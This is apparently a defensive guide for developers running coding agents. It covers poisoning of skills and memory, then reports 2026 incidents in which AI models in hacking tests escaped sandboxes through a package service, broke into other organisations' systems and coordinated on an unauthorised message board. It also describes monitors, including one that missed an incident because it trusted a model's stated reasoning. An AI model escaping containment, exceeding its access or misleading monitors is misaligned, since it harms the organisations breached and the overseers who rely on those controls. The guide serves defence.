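OpenClaw watches the skill folders and can load a changed skill on the agent's next turn, in the middle of a conversation. Its guidance for operators is therefore to treat those folders as trusted code and restrict who can change them.

The strongest response is to block sessions that read outside text from writing to the agent's memory or skills. The agent then forgets what it learned in those sessions, including useful facts such as how to build the project. An operator who wants to keep those facts can store the memory files in git and approve each change. Memory notes are short, so reviewing them takes far less time than reviewing code, but a false preference can look harmless among true ones.

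### A capable model that looks for a way out

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened without an attacker planting any text. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in a hacking test in July got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents coordinated this over several days on an unauthorised message board. Anthropic has reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests that should have had no internet connection.

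Both companies were running the models with reduced safeguards and had asked them to attack something. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent fixing a billing bug would behave like this, and Anthropic thinks it unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic's cases also began with a setup mistake that left the internet connection open. OpenAI's case is more worrying for anyone relying on a sandbox, because the agents got out through a package service that OpenAI had deliberately let them reach. The same service let agents in separate sandboxes exchange messages. A developer whose sessions share a package mirror should therefore make it read-only for the agents, keep it up to date and limit its internet access to what it needs.

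The agents in OpenAI's test mostly got into trouble over tasks they couldn't solve. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Coding agents face a smaller version of this problem whenever a restriction blocks the obvious solution. An operator can make it acceptable for the agent to stop without finishing. Anthropic advises its testing partners to check that a task is possible before they start, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. The developer could add that the agent should stop and tell her if the tests need a network. She will get more unfinished tasks back, and the agent could still ignore the instruction.

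A virtual machine is better than a container for a capable agent that works unattended for hours, because the agent has time to look for flaws in a shared kernel. After the incidents, Anthropic moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger isolation, and it now has its models try to break out so that it can fix the flaws they find. The main drawback for the developer is that a virtual machine takes more effort to set up.

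Monitoring can catch some of what gets through. Anthropic built a classifier that checks actions in its tests before they run. If it detects an escape attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour when tested on the three incidents it had studied in depth. This is encouraging but not a fully independent test, because Anthropic developed them after learning of the incidents. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have stopped two of the three. Another monitor, which checks transcripts afterwards, missed the worst incident because it relied on the model's written reasoning that the targets were simulated. Monitors should therefore give more weight to an agent's actions and network connections than to its explanations.

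Newer models reduce the risk, but these controls are still needed. In a simulated version of one test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to real systems.

Anthropic paused its outside hacking tests and some of its training, and OpenAI delayed training runs and is using significantly more computing power for monitoring. The freelance developer can do something much simpler. Her proxy can record every address a task contacts and how much data it sends, and she can read the list before she accepts the agent's work. This takes a few minutes per task. It won't stop a theft through GitHub, but if she sees an unusually large upload, she will know to replace her passwords that day.
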